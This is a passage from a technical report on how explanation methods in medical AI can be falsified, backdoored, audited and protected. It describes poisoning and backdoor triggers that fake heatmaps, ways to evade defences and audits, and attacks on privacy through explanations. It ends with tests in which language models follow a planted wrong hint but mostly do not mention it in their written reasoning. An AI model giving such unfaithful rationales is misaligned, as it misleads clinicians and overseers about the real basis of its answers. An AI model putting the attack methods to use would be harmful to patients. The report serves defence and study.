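prediction error + λ × (distance between the heatmap and the one the attacker wants),

where λ sets how much the false heatmap matters. The table shows the results when the attack targeted Grad-CAM. The images were ImageNet photographs, none of them medical, and each goal had its own threshold for counting a heatmap as falsified.

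| Attacker's goal | ResNet50 accuracy | Heatmaps falsified | DenseNet121 accuracy | Heatmaps falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 76.1% | – | 74.4% | – |
| Highlight the image border | 74.2% | 97% | 73.7% | 82% |
| Hide the most important pixels | 74.7% | 99.9% | 73.1% | 98% |
| Shift the heatmap's centre | 74.7% | 67% | 72.4% | 73% |
| Swap the heatmaps of two classes | 75.9% | 76–88% | 71.7% | 0–4% |

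Swapping two classes failed on DenseNet121, but the other manipulations mostly worked and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points or less. A hospital would struggle to notice so small a drop, because on a test of 1,000 images, chance alone can move an accuracy of 76% by about 2.6 points either way. The hospital also usually doesn't know how accurate the model was before the manipulation.

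The same technique works on tables of data. In a model that predicted people's income, Heo and colleagues hid the influence of race and sex from the explanation while keeping the model's accuracy essentially the same.

A backdoored model is harder to catch because it behaves normally until an input carries the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* fine-tunes a network on a mixture of clean images and images marked with a trigger. It trains the network to keep its correct predictions and original heatmaps on clean images, but to produce a false heatmap, a wrong prediction, or both on marked images. To disguise a wrong prediction completely, the attacker trains the network to show the heatmap the original network would have shown. One model can also hold several triggers, each with its own false heatmap.

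On an X-ray, the trigger might be a small bright square beside the letter that marks the patient's left side. An acceptance test with 10,000 ordinary scans would include none with that square, so the model would pass.

Backdoors usually enter a model through poisoned training data, according to Baniecki and Biecek. Falsifying explanations by poisoning alone looked fragile in the Master's thesis mentioned earlier, but Noppel describes more successful attacks of this kind on LIME and SHAP. They exploit the fact that a model's probability can change without changing its final answer. Suppose a model classifies a mole as malignant when the probability is above 0.5, and one mole scores 0.95. In a clean model, covering the mole's ragged edge lowers the score to 0.6, and covering the ruler beside it changes nothing. In a poisoned model, covering the ruler lowers the score to 0.6, and covering the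 edge changes nothing. Both models answer "malignant" every time, but LIME fits its explanation to the probabilities, so it attributes the poisoned model's answer to the ruler.

The attacker teaches the model this behaviour by adding training examples altered in the same way LIME alters its copies. Noppel and colleagues tested the attacks on everyday photographs and on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. The attacks could hide the features that mattered, hide a sensitive feature, or draw attention away from a trigger.

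Accuracy tests miss all of this because they compare only final answers, and only on the inputs in the test.

### Where the weights and the data came from

Before running any technical test, a hospital should ask who trained the model, on what data and from which starting weights. Many medical networks start from public weights trained on everyday photographs, and the vendor may know nothing about those photographs.

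The vendor can do more at this stage than the hospital can. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3,000 experiments on defences against backdoors that change predictions. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset tested, only Metasift was effective, reducing the trigger's success rate to 1% or less while keeping accuracy on clean images at roughly 66% to 80%. Metasift works before training begins, so a hospital that buys a finished model can't apply it.

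The vendor should also keep a dated list of the training files and their labels, with a hash of each. If someone later finds a suspicious pattern, such as the 25 relabelled toddlers in the stroke experiment, the list shows whether those labels were there from the start.

### Hashes and a trusted copy

Once the hospital has accepted a version of the system, it can record a hash of that version, as a scanner does for a signed scan. The hash should cover the image preprocessing, the baseline, the SHAP reference patients and the versions of the software libraries as well as the model file, because the explanation also depends on the code that computes it and on that code's settings. For example, an attacker could change every heatmap without touching the model by replacing the black baseline image used for Integrated Gradients.

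The hospital should keep the hashes on a separate computer and check them each time the software starts. This check detects a replaced file, but not a change to the model in the computer's memory afterward. Every legitimate update also changes the hash, so someone has to approve the new version, and an attacker who gets a false model into an official update will have it approved too.

If the hospital stores a trusted copy offline, staff can find out what a changed file does by running both versions on the same scans and comparing the predicted diseases, probabilities and heatmaps. Comparing probabilities as well as predicted diseases makes a poisoned model easier to detect, especially if some of the scans have parts covered, like the copies LIME makes.

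The hospital can also compute the heatmap itself from the stored weights and compare it with the one on the clinician's screen. A large difference would expose a system that takes its predictions from one model and its explanations from another. Small numerical differences between graphics cards are normal, and methods that add random noise need the same seed for both runs.

None of this helps if the trusted copy already gave manipulated explanations when it arrived. Heo and colleagues point out that regulators can't see the original explanation unless the owner hands over the original model or the training data. And if the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the hospital has no file to hash.

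### Removing a manipulation

A hospital or vendor with doubts about a model can try to clean it. The best-known method, fine-pruning, alternates between removing some of the network's units and retraining it on images known to be clean, with the aim of removing its response to the trigger. The pruning assumes that a few units respond strongly to the trigger. Noppel points out that manipulations of the explanation may not work through such units, particularly when the prediction stays correct. In an earlier study, Fang and Choromanska tried fine-pruning and three other standard defences against backdoors that falsify heatmaps. Noppel reports that not all of them worked.

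The record of defences against ordinary backdoors is also discouraging. Apart from Metasift, the defences that Abad and colleagues tested on ImageNet either left the trigger working or ruined the model's accuracy. Many had done well in their original papers, but over 73% of the 183 papers reviewed used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny images, and only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker.

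As of their 2024 survey, Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no clean-up method designed for manipulated explanations. Noppel's April 2026 dissertation lists one, from *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024). It does not require retraining the model.

The method changes a network's batch normalisation, a step that keeps the signals between layers in a steady range. Each layer has many channels, and each channel detects one learned pattern. For a signal X in one channel, ordinary batch normalisation computes

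γ × (X − m) / s + β,

where m and s are an average and a spread stored during training, and γ and β are two more numbers that the network has learned. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out here.) Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked networks with the originals and found that batch normalisation absorbed much of the attack, leaving the other weights nearly unchanged. Their defence discards γ and β and calculates the average and spread afresh from the images that the network is processing at that moment.

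They tested it against the three attacks from *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for marked images. The heatmap error is the mean squared difference from the heatmap of an unattacked network.

| Attack | Explanation | Heatmap error, before → after defence | Trigger success, before → after | Accuracy after defence |
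|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Grad-CAM | 0.33 → 0.05 | – | 85% |
| Prediction-preserving | Plain gradient | 0.13 → 0.03 | – | 73% |
| Dual | Grad-CAM | 0.35 → 0.04 | 100% → 1% | 84% |
| Dual | Plain gradient | 0.21 → 0.03 | 100% → 4% | 75% |
| Explanation-preserving | Grad-CAM | 0.02 → 0.03 | 100% → 0% | 83% |
| Explanation-preserving | Plain gradient | 0.01 → 0.03 | 100% → 3% | 41% |

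The defence worked very well for Grad-CAM but was much weaker for the plain gradient. When the attacker had trained the false heatmaps with a measure based on structural similarity instead of squared error, the defence barely improved the plain gradient's heatmaps on marked images and, in two of the three attacks, worsened those on clean images. On the traffic signs, the explanation-preserving attack on the plain gradient still succeeded 57% of the time. Kadir and colleagues blame these weaker results on the instability of the plain gradient.

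The defence also works best when the network processes more than five images at once, because it takes its averages from the whole batch. A patient's heatmap, and even the prediction, could then depend on which other patients' scans are in the batch. That would be a problem in a clinic, where doctors expect the same scan to give the same result each time. Running one scan at a time avoids this, and in one test the defence still worked that way, though with a slightly larger heatmap error.

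Kadir and colleagues ran limited tests of an attacker who knows about the defence. In one, the attacker altered only the weights outside batch normalisation. In another, the attacker used the defender's version of normalisation during the attack. Both attempts cut the model's accuracy on clean images from 91% to about 12%, or to between 38% and 47% with the defence in place, a drop that any acceptance test would catch. But these are two simple workarounds, and Noppel still lists the defence's resistance to an attacker who expects it as an open question.

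An easier way round this defence is to supply a network without batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues found that the attacks also worked on such networks, and left defending them to future work. Vision transformers, like those in the skin-lesion benchmark, generally don't use batch normalisation.

Adding noise doesn't remove a manipulation either. Heo and colleagues added noise to the weights of an altered network, and the false heatmaps mostly stayed. Noppel added noise to the images to disrupt the trigger, but accuracy on clean images began to fall at a tenth of the noise level needed to start weakening the backdoor.

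When Heo and colleagues manipulated a network until its SmoothGrad heatmaps looked convincingly false, the network lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy (counting an answer as right if the true class was among the top five), a drop that an acceptance test could detect. However, when Noppel built SmoothGrad into the training of a backdoor on CIFAR-10, the model kept an accuracy of about 90%.

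### Repeating the same tests

A hospital can detect changes in a system's behaviour with a fixed reference set of a few hundred scans. It stores the system's predictions and explanations for these scans on the day it accepts the system, then reruns the set after every update and at regular intervals to compare the results. The vendor shouldn't know which scans are in the set, because it could train the model to behave well on just those scans.

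The hospital can also use the reference set to check whether the explanations were right. Heo and colleagues checked explanations with a deletion test like the one Rieger and Hansen used. If a heatmap is right, deleting its brightest areas should hurt the prediction much more than deleting areas at random. For a network altered to hide its most important pixels, deleting areas in the order the false heatmap ranked them hurt the prediction less than random deletion did. The original network's heatmap still picked out the areas that the altered network relied on, so the attack had changed the explanation but left how the model made its predictions almost unchanged.

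This deletion test needs no trusted copy, so it is one of the few checks that can expose a model that was already manipulated when it was delivered. But a scan with holes doesn't look like a real one, so a vendor could train the model to recognise the test, much as Slack and colleagues trained a model to recognise the artificial records that SHAP and LIME create. Nobody appears to have tried this against the deletion test.

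Running a second explanation method can also help, because an attack on one method may not fool another. When Heo and colleagues moved ResNet50's Grad-CAM heatmaps to the image border, fewer than 1% of the heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) moved with them. An attack on LRP, however, falsified 42% of the Grad-CAM heatmaps. Noppel also found that a backdoor built for one method often fails to fool another, but built a single backdoor that fooled the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which is related to both Grad-CAM and LRP. The vendor therefore shouldn't know which second method will be used.

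A reference set of clean scans will never set off a backdoor. Noppel recommends collecting suspicious inputs while the system is in use and testing the model on them regularly, since a backdoor may be detectable only once someone has triggered it. A hospital could do this with scans on which the radiologist and the model strongly disagreed. To look for a trigger, it could cover small patches of each scan in turn and check whether covering a patch outside the body reverses the finding.

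### Proving that an explanation came from the approved model

If the vendor refuses to release the weights, a cryptographic proof can partly replace the hash. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed such a proof for LIME. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the vendor to one set of weights without revealing them. For each patient, it then returns the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the hospital verify that the vendor carried out the calculation correctly but discloses nothing about the weights.

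A valid proof prevents the vendor from using one model for the prediction and another for the explanation, swapping models for certain patients, or quietly changing LIME's settings. The vendor also can't rerun LIME until the random copies give a convenient answer, because LIME's randomness comes from a number the vendor commits to in advance and another the customer sends with each query.

Producing a proof takes far more computing than running LIME. To save time, the vendor proves only that its solution for LIME's linear model is within a small margin of the best possible one, instead of repeating the fitting inside the proof. With the variant that Yadav and colleagues consider most practical, a proof took 1.17 minutes to produce and 0.11 seconds to check. A version that first searches for the nearest point where the prediction changes took 4.85 minutes per proof. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs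 for 500 patients a day would take the server almost ten hours.

Those times are for networks with two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features, on a server with 64 processors. The data concerned income and credit, not health. Such a network has fewer than a thousand weights, whereas one for chest X-rays has millions. Proofs therefore look feasible for small risk models, but these results give little reason to expect them for heatmaps on scans.

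The proof also doesn't rule out a committed model designed to produce misleading explanations. A model with the hidden rule of Slack and colleagues would pass, because LIME did query the committed model and get those outputs. The altered networks of Heo and colleagues would pass a similar proof for Grad-CAM, since the false heatmaps are the correct output of those weights. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it requires a proof of how the vendor trained the model.

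Researchers are working on such proofs. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular program for building risk models out of many small decision trees. With it, a vendor can prove that it knows a dataset from which the declared training procedure produces exactly this model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs that stop a language model's trainer from substituting other weights or changing the declared design or training objective.

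A proof that covered the whole of training would stop a vendor from secretly adding a term that rewards false heatmaps to the objective. It wouldn't stop poisoning, because correctly training on poisoned data still gives a valid proof. The proof also keeps the dataset secret, so an independent auditor would have to inspect the data and confirm that they match the vendor's commitment.

### Cybersecurity rules

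The main European and American rules deal with tampering in general. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to mislead the model. A heatmap is arguably an output, but the article doesn't mention explanations. The duty to withstand tampering also refers only to third parties, so it doesn't obviously cover a vendor that falsifies its own explanations.

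In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 requires makers of connected medical devices to plan for security flaws, provide updates and list the software components in each device. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2023 premarket cybersecurity guidance also recommends that devices verify the integrity of their software, which they can do with hashes and signatures. The component list needn't describe the training data or the settings of the explanation method, so a hospital with a compliant list might still be unable to tell whether either had changed.

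## Limiting who can see explanations and how often

A hospital or vendor can restrict who sees explanations, because they contain information an attacker can use. An explanation shows which features or pixels matter most to the model. It may also help someone copy the model or find out whether a patient's record was in the training data. The benefit of restricting access depends on how much information the explanations leak, which varies a lot between methods.

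### Copying the model

An attacker who copies a model can use the copy's weights to design altered scans that may also fool the original. Some explanations make copying easy. If a model calculates risk as 3x₁ + 10x₂ plus a constant, its gradient is (3, 10) for every patient, so a single gradient explanation reveals everything in the formula except the constant. Neural networks are harder to copy, but gradients still help. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues with a network that reads handwritten digits. A copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

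LIME and SHAP reveal less than raw gradients, but an attacker can still use them to copy a model. In the attack that *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) presents, the attacker changes the features that the explanation ranked highest, submits the new record, and trains a copy on the model's answers. On a public breast cancer dataset, some copies made the same predictions as the original on every test record after only 100 queries.

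That result doesn't show that the explanations made the difference. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack but picked the features at random, and this worked just as well. The tests covered six datasets and five types of model, with each target model retrained on ten different splits of the data. Compared with random choice, following SHAP's ranking lowered the agreement between copy and original by an average of 0.16 percentage points, and following LIME's lowered it by 0.64. On the breast cancer data, the only medical dataset, SHAP's ranking raised agreement by about 1 point.

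One part of LIME's output did help the attacker. LIME sorts numerical values into bands, such as creatinine between 0.8 and 1.0, and shows the edges of each band. Placing new queries next to these edges raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on crop data. But the edges are the quartiles of the vendor's reference data, so an attacker with similar records can calculate them. In the twelve cases where the vendor's edges clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked about equally well.

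Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses no explanations. On datasets with numerical features, it beat the original attack by about 7 points, and by about 16 points when the service hid LIME's edges. It did slightly worse on purely categorical data. The attacker had similar records, knew the type of model and received exact probabilities. Under those conditions, hiding SHAP or LIME explanations does little to stop someone from copying a risk model.

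### Revealing who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If all the training patients had HIV, confirming that a patient was among them reveals the diagnosis. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the attack can also reveal where a person received care, but that the attacker must already know something about that person.

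In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether explanations help an attacker find out if a record was in a model's training data. One such explanation is the gradient, whose entries measure how much the output changes when each feature of the record changes slightly. A model is usually more certain about records it was trained on, and when it is certain, small changes to the record barely affect its output, so the gradient's entries are small and close together. The attacker calculates their variance, Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)², where gᵢ is each entry and ḡ is their average, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the variance is below a threshold.

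The researchers ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half the records in each attack came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on 67,330 hospital stays in Texas, where the model predicted a patient's main procedure from 6,170 yes-or-no features. It failed on records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals, where the model predicted readmission from 127 features.

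The likely reason is overfitting, in which a model learns its training records too closely. The Texas model was right for 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. For the diabetes model, the figures were 64% and 61%. A hospital can compare a model's accuracy on training and new records before it worries about explanations.

LIME and SmoothGrad gave the attacker no advantage, even on the Texas data. An attacker who combined explanations with predictions did no better than one who used only the more revealing of the two. Hiding the explanation may therefore achieve little if the system still shows exact probabilities.

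*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger leaks, including from LIME and SmoothGrad. It tested 15 explanation methods on everyday photographs and traffic signs, not medical images, and gave the attacker only the explanation. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 training images that the attack identified while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the images not used in training. Guessing would identify 0.1%.

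| Explanation | Standard attack | Stronger attack | Stronger attack, no shared training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.07% | 10.4% | 5.7% |
| LIME | 0.37% | 10.3% | 4.6% |
| SHAP | 0.41% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.93% |

The standard attack hardly worked, which fits what Shokri and colleagues found for LIME and SmoothGrad. Ben Hmida and colleagues prepared the stronger attack using non-member examples from a different source than the training images, so it may have learned partly to tell two kinds of image apart. They also ran each attack 20 times and reported the best run. For both reasons, the higher numbers are best read as a worst case.

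Counterfactual explanations state a small change to the record that would alter the decision, such as "your risk would be low if your blood pressure were 10 points lower". *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes how an attacker can use the size of that change to infer whether a record was in the training data (a membership attack), because training records tend to lie further from the point where the decision flips. According to Oksuz and colleagues, adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of one membership attack on brain recordings (EEGs) from 58% to 77%.

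### Revealing a patient's values

An explanation can also reveal the record it explains. In the simple risk model from the section on checking records, each g/dL of haemoglobin below 15 adds 3 points. Anyone who knows the model and finds a printout with a score of +3 for haemoglobin can tell that the patient's value was 14. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar attack by Luo and colleagues on machine learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker used their own queries to learn how features and SHAP scores were related, then used another person's scores to estimate that person's data.

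Explanations that show similar past patients leak the most data, because they display training records directly. Shokri and colleagues showed that, for some datasets with many features, an attacker could recover almost the entire training set. Patients from minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to influence the model more and so appear more often as explanations.

### An attack that uses explanations

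*eXIAA*, the earlier example of an attack that works without the model's weights, relies on the model's predictions and explanations. Suppose the attacker wants to disturb the heatmap for a photograph of a dog, and the model's second most likely answer is "cat". The attacker finds a photograph that the model very confidently calls a cat, requests its explanation, and selects the pixel values that count most towards "cat". The attacker then blends these into the dog photograph at the same positions:

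new value = (1 − α) × dog + α × cat

This attack takes a single step, whereas many others need hundreds. The next table shows how much the explanation changed, as a percentage of the original scores, when α was 0.03 and the attacker used the top 10% of the cat's positive scores. The researchers also added random noise for comparison. DeepLIFT SHAP estimates SHAP scores for neural networks quickly.

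| Explanation | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | Vision transformer, attack | Vision transformer, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 49% | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Integrated Gradients | 41% | 39% | 38% | 13% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 38% | 35% | 72% | 32% |

The attack changed the model's confidence in its prediction by only about 1 percentage point. Without access to explanations, the attacker wouldn't know which pixel values to copy from the cat. Withholding explanations would therefore remove an advantage on the vision transformer, where the attack moved the explanations more than twice as far as noise did. It would hardly help on ResNet-18, because noise worked nearly as well there and requires no access to explanations.

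It is also unclear how easily people would notice the changes, because the researchers didn't ask anyone to look for them. A pixel value can change by at most about 8 of 255 levels when α is 0.03, and by 38 when it is 0.15, the highest setting tested. The researchers chose the range of α to run from undetectable to "quite visible". By SSIM, the similarity measure they used, the noise altered the photographs less than the attack did.

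The tests used only everyday photographs. The attacker also can't choose where the false heatmap points, so the heatmap might look odd to a radiologist. The attack assumes the model picks one answer per image, but the chest X-ray models described earlier look for five findings at once. The paper leaves such models to future work.

### The controls

A system can show different users different amounts of detail. A patient might see the result and its main reasons, a doctor the full heatmap or ranking, and an auditor the exact scores. Imam argues that designers of healthcare systems should consider how much explanation to give users, because too much can expose the system to attack. But a malicious user can look just like an honest one. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, point out that users and attackers handle explanations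 in much the same way and differ only in their intentions.

Query limits work well against attacks that need huge numbers of queries. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, copying an image classifier to 81% accuracy took 2.5 million gradient queries. At a limit of 200 a day, those queries would take 34 years, but the 100 used to copy the breast cancer model would take half a day. The limit should cover predictions as well as explanations. It should also apply to the whole organisation as well as to each account, because otherwise an attacker can open more accounts.

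A log can record who requested each explanation and when. Staff can search it for hundreds of nearly identical patient records, which few clinicians would submit. Logging doesn't prevent the first attack, but it can deter insiders and let investigators see what an attacker learned. The log should store a reference to each explanation instead of a readable copy, since the explanation may reveal patient data.

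Encryption protects explanations while they travel across the network or sit in storage. It would have prevented the haemoglobin leak if the thief had found an encrypted file, but not if the thief had found a printout. It has no effect on someone with permission to read the explanation.

Delaying explanations slows attacks that have to see each result before choosing the next change. If every explanation arrived an hour late, an attack with 500 such steps would take three weeks. The single-step attack in *eXIAA* would be delayed by only about an hour.

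The remaining controls make the explanation less exact. A system can show only the top three features, round the scores, lower the resolution of a heatmap or add random noise.

### What rounding and noise do to a ranking

Suppose a patient's risk is 26 points above average, and SHAP divides the difference among four features. The table shows the effect of rounding and one possible result of adding noise.

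| Feature | Exact score | Rounded to 5 | Rounded to 10 | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Kidney function | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Haemoglobin | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Age | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2.9 |

Rounding to the nearest 5 creates a tie for first place, and rounding to the nearest 10 makes three features look equally important. In the noisy version, kidney function overtakes earlier admissions. The scores also no longer add up to 26, so a doctor can't use the total to check them.

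Rounding offers no guarantee of privacy, because one patient's record can still push a score from one rounded value to the next. Differential privacy does offer one. It requires that adding or removing any single patient hardly changes the chance of seeing a given output. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one patient, and any set S of outputs,

P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^η × P(output in S, given D′).

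Researchers usually write ε for η, but here ε already stands for the perturbation budget. A smaller η means better privacy. The guarantee also limits membership attacks, since an attack that wrongly labels a share q of non-members as members can correctly label at most a share e^η × q of the members. With η = 1 and q = 0.1%, that limit is 0.27%.

The amount of noise needed depends on how far one training patient can move the scores. If each of the four scores can move by at most 0.5, they can move by at most 2 in total. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale 2/η then satisfies the rule. With η = 1, the noise would move kidney function above earlier admissions about 20% of the time.

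That covers only one explanation. Each further explanation reveals a little more, and under the simplest rule the values of η add up. To release 100 explanations with a total η of 1, each could have an η of only 0.01, so the scale of the noise would have to rise from 2 to 200. The order of the top two features would then be almost random. Differential privacy at this stage therefore works only with a strict query limit or a weak guarantee.

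Fixed noise without such a calculation is also vulnerable to repeated requests. If the system draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can ask for the same explanation 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to about a tenth. The system should store each noisy answer and return it when the same request is repeated.

### Private training and cheaper noise

A developer can instead apply differential privacy once, during training, by limiting each record's influence on the weights and adding noise at every step. The privacy guarantee then covers any number of explanations that depend only on the model. It doesn't cover the reference patients that SHAP uses, because SHAP takes those values directly from patient records.

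In the tests by Ben Hmida and colleagues, private training lowered the models' accuracy by between 2.5% and 10%. It cut the hit rate for SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 from 10.4% to 0.2%, but the rate for LIME on traffic signs fell only from 21.5% to 18.5%. The models used values of η between 8 and 10, and even e⁸ is about 3,000. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the formula allows a hit rate above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A hospital should ask a vendor for the value of η, because "differentially private" means little without it.

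Ben Hmida and colleagues propose a defence that needs fewer resources and does not change the model. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, it searches for settings that leak less. For the others, it cuts off extreme scores, sets weak ones to zero and adds noise. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the hit rate from 10.4% to 0.8% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 0.1% for LIME. Across all their tests, they report reductions of 46.5% to 95%.

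They also report that the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average, but they measured usefulness only as stability under small changes to the image. Identical heatmaps for every patient would again score well on that measure. They didn't check whether the hardened explanations still marked the right features. The published procedure also seems to use an attack trained on the original explanations, and an attack retrained on the hardened ones might do better.

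Adding small amounts of noise to explanations may do little to prevent attackers from copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues, in which simple disturbances to the explanation changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

### Which attackers the controls stop

The table applies the controls to the three attackers from the threat statement: a patient who uploads images to an app, an insider at the hospital, and a vendor that wants to hide a flaw in its model.

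| Control | Patient with an app | Insider with a login | Dishonest vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail | Hides the ranking or heatmap | No effect on staff who need the detail | Helps to hide the flaw |
| Query limit | Stops attacks that need very many queries | The same | Can block an audit |
| Logging | May expose repeated queries | Deters, and helps an investigation | Can reveal an audit to the vendor |
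| Encryption | Protects other patients' explanations | No effect on permitted access | No effect |
| Delay | Slows step-by-step attacks | The same | Slows an audit |
| Rounding or noise | Hides small differences | The same | Makes false explanations harder to spot |

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate every explanation privately, so none of these controls stop them. Someone without the weights can develop the attack on a substitute model. In the earlier test on a commercial X-ray prototype, the attackers designed their changes this way without needing the vendor's heatmaps.

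Attackers can also produce explanations from predictions alone, since anyone allowed enough queries can run LIME themselves. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on image classifiers that kept part of its advantage when the attacker had to reconstruct the explanations this way. Turning off the heatmap but still returning exact probabilities therefore doesn't fully protect the explanations. Returning only "high risk" or "low risk" would make them harder to reconstruct, but a patient may have good reasons to want the exact probability.

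Insiders are a problem because their access is legitimate. A radiologist who opens 80 explanations a day for work can misuse a few of them without exceeding any sensible limit. The hospital can let the radiologist open explanations only for patients in their care, but it can't tell whether someone is viewing a heatmap for work or to misuse it.

Secrecy protects a dishonest vendor. The paired-record test for a forbidden feature, described earlier, looks just like an attack in a monitoring system. A vendor that runs the system can block the audit and call this a security measure, or detect the audit and behave well until it ends.

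### What clinicians and auditors need

The controls that most hinder an attacker also hinder the clinician. A doctor treating a suspected stroke can't wait an hour for the heatmap, and a low-resolution heatmap may not show which of two neighbouring spots on a lung the model reacted to. Noise can give two doctors different rankings for the same patient, which is especially awkward when they discuss the case. For staff treating the patient, logging and encryption are easier to justify than delay or noise because they leave the explanation intact.

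Auditors need more access than clinicians do, because the tests in the earlier sections require unrounded scores, the random seed, the reference patients and permission to submit many unusual records. A hospital can set up a separate audit account with these rights, open it only during audits, and keep the log on its own computers so that the vendor doesn't know which records the auditor chose. If the vendor hosts the model, it will still see the queries, so the auditor should disguise them as described earlier.

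### Transparency law

European and American law limits how much a vendor can hide, but doesn't entitle everyone to every detail. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Providers owe this duty to the hospital, so they can restrict heatmaps to hospital staff without breaching it. The article doesn't prescribe heatmaps or any other method of explanation.

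The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date. The right covers only decisions based on systems listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing, but not diagnostic devices in general, so many patients whose scans go through an AI system won't have this right.

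The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the person must be able to understand which personal data the system used and how, so a complex formula isn't enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must disclose the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The rule often won't apply when a doctor makes the final decision, though the court held in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person receiving it relies on it heavily.

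In the United States, federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies this condition. A vendor whose software calculates risk scores from patient records could lose the exemption by hiding the reasons for the scores from clinicians, and would then have to meet the FDA's requirements for medical devices. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

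## Written explanations from language models

Doctors and patients can also get explanations from language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which give reasons in plain sentences instead of a heatmap or a ranking. A language model writes text piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. It produces both a diagnosis and the accompanying written rationale this way.

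Attribution methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM apply a fixed formula to the model, so their scores describe some property of its calculation, even when an attacker has distorted them. No formula connects a written rationale to whatever produced the answer. A model might diagnose pneumonia because the words "nursing home" appear in the record, then write that the fever and cough point to pneumonia. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it gives the real basis for the answer, so this one would be unfaithful even though it is medically correct.

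Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can influence the answer, because the model continues from its own text, but it is not guaranteed to.

### How often the stated reason matters

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps before its answer and had to support every step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out the text quoted for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

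This doesn't prove that the other 90% of the steps were false. A patient with pneumonia may have a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in the lungs, and removing any one of them can leave the diagnosis unchanged even if the model used all three. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower limit on the reasoning's influence.

They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT-5 originally gave only eight wrong answers, and an uncertain answer changes easily whatever the researchers remove. Overall, the removals lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

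In another of their experiments, the researchers added a one-line hint that named a wrong option as correct. This gives stronger evidence because they introduced the cause of the answer themselves.

| Model | Chose the option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Rationale mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

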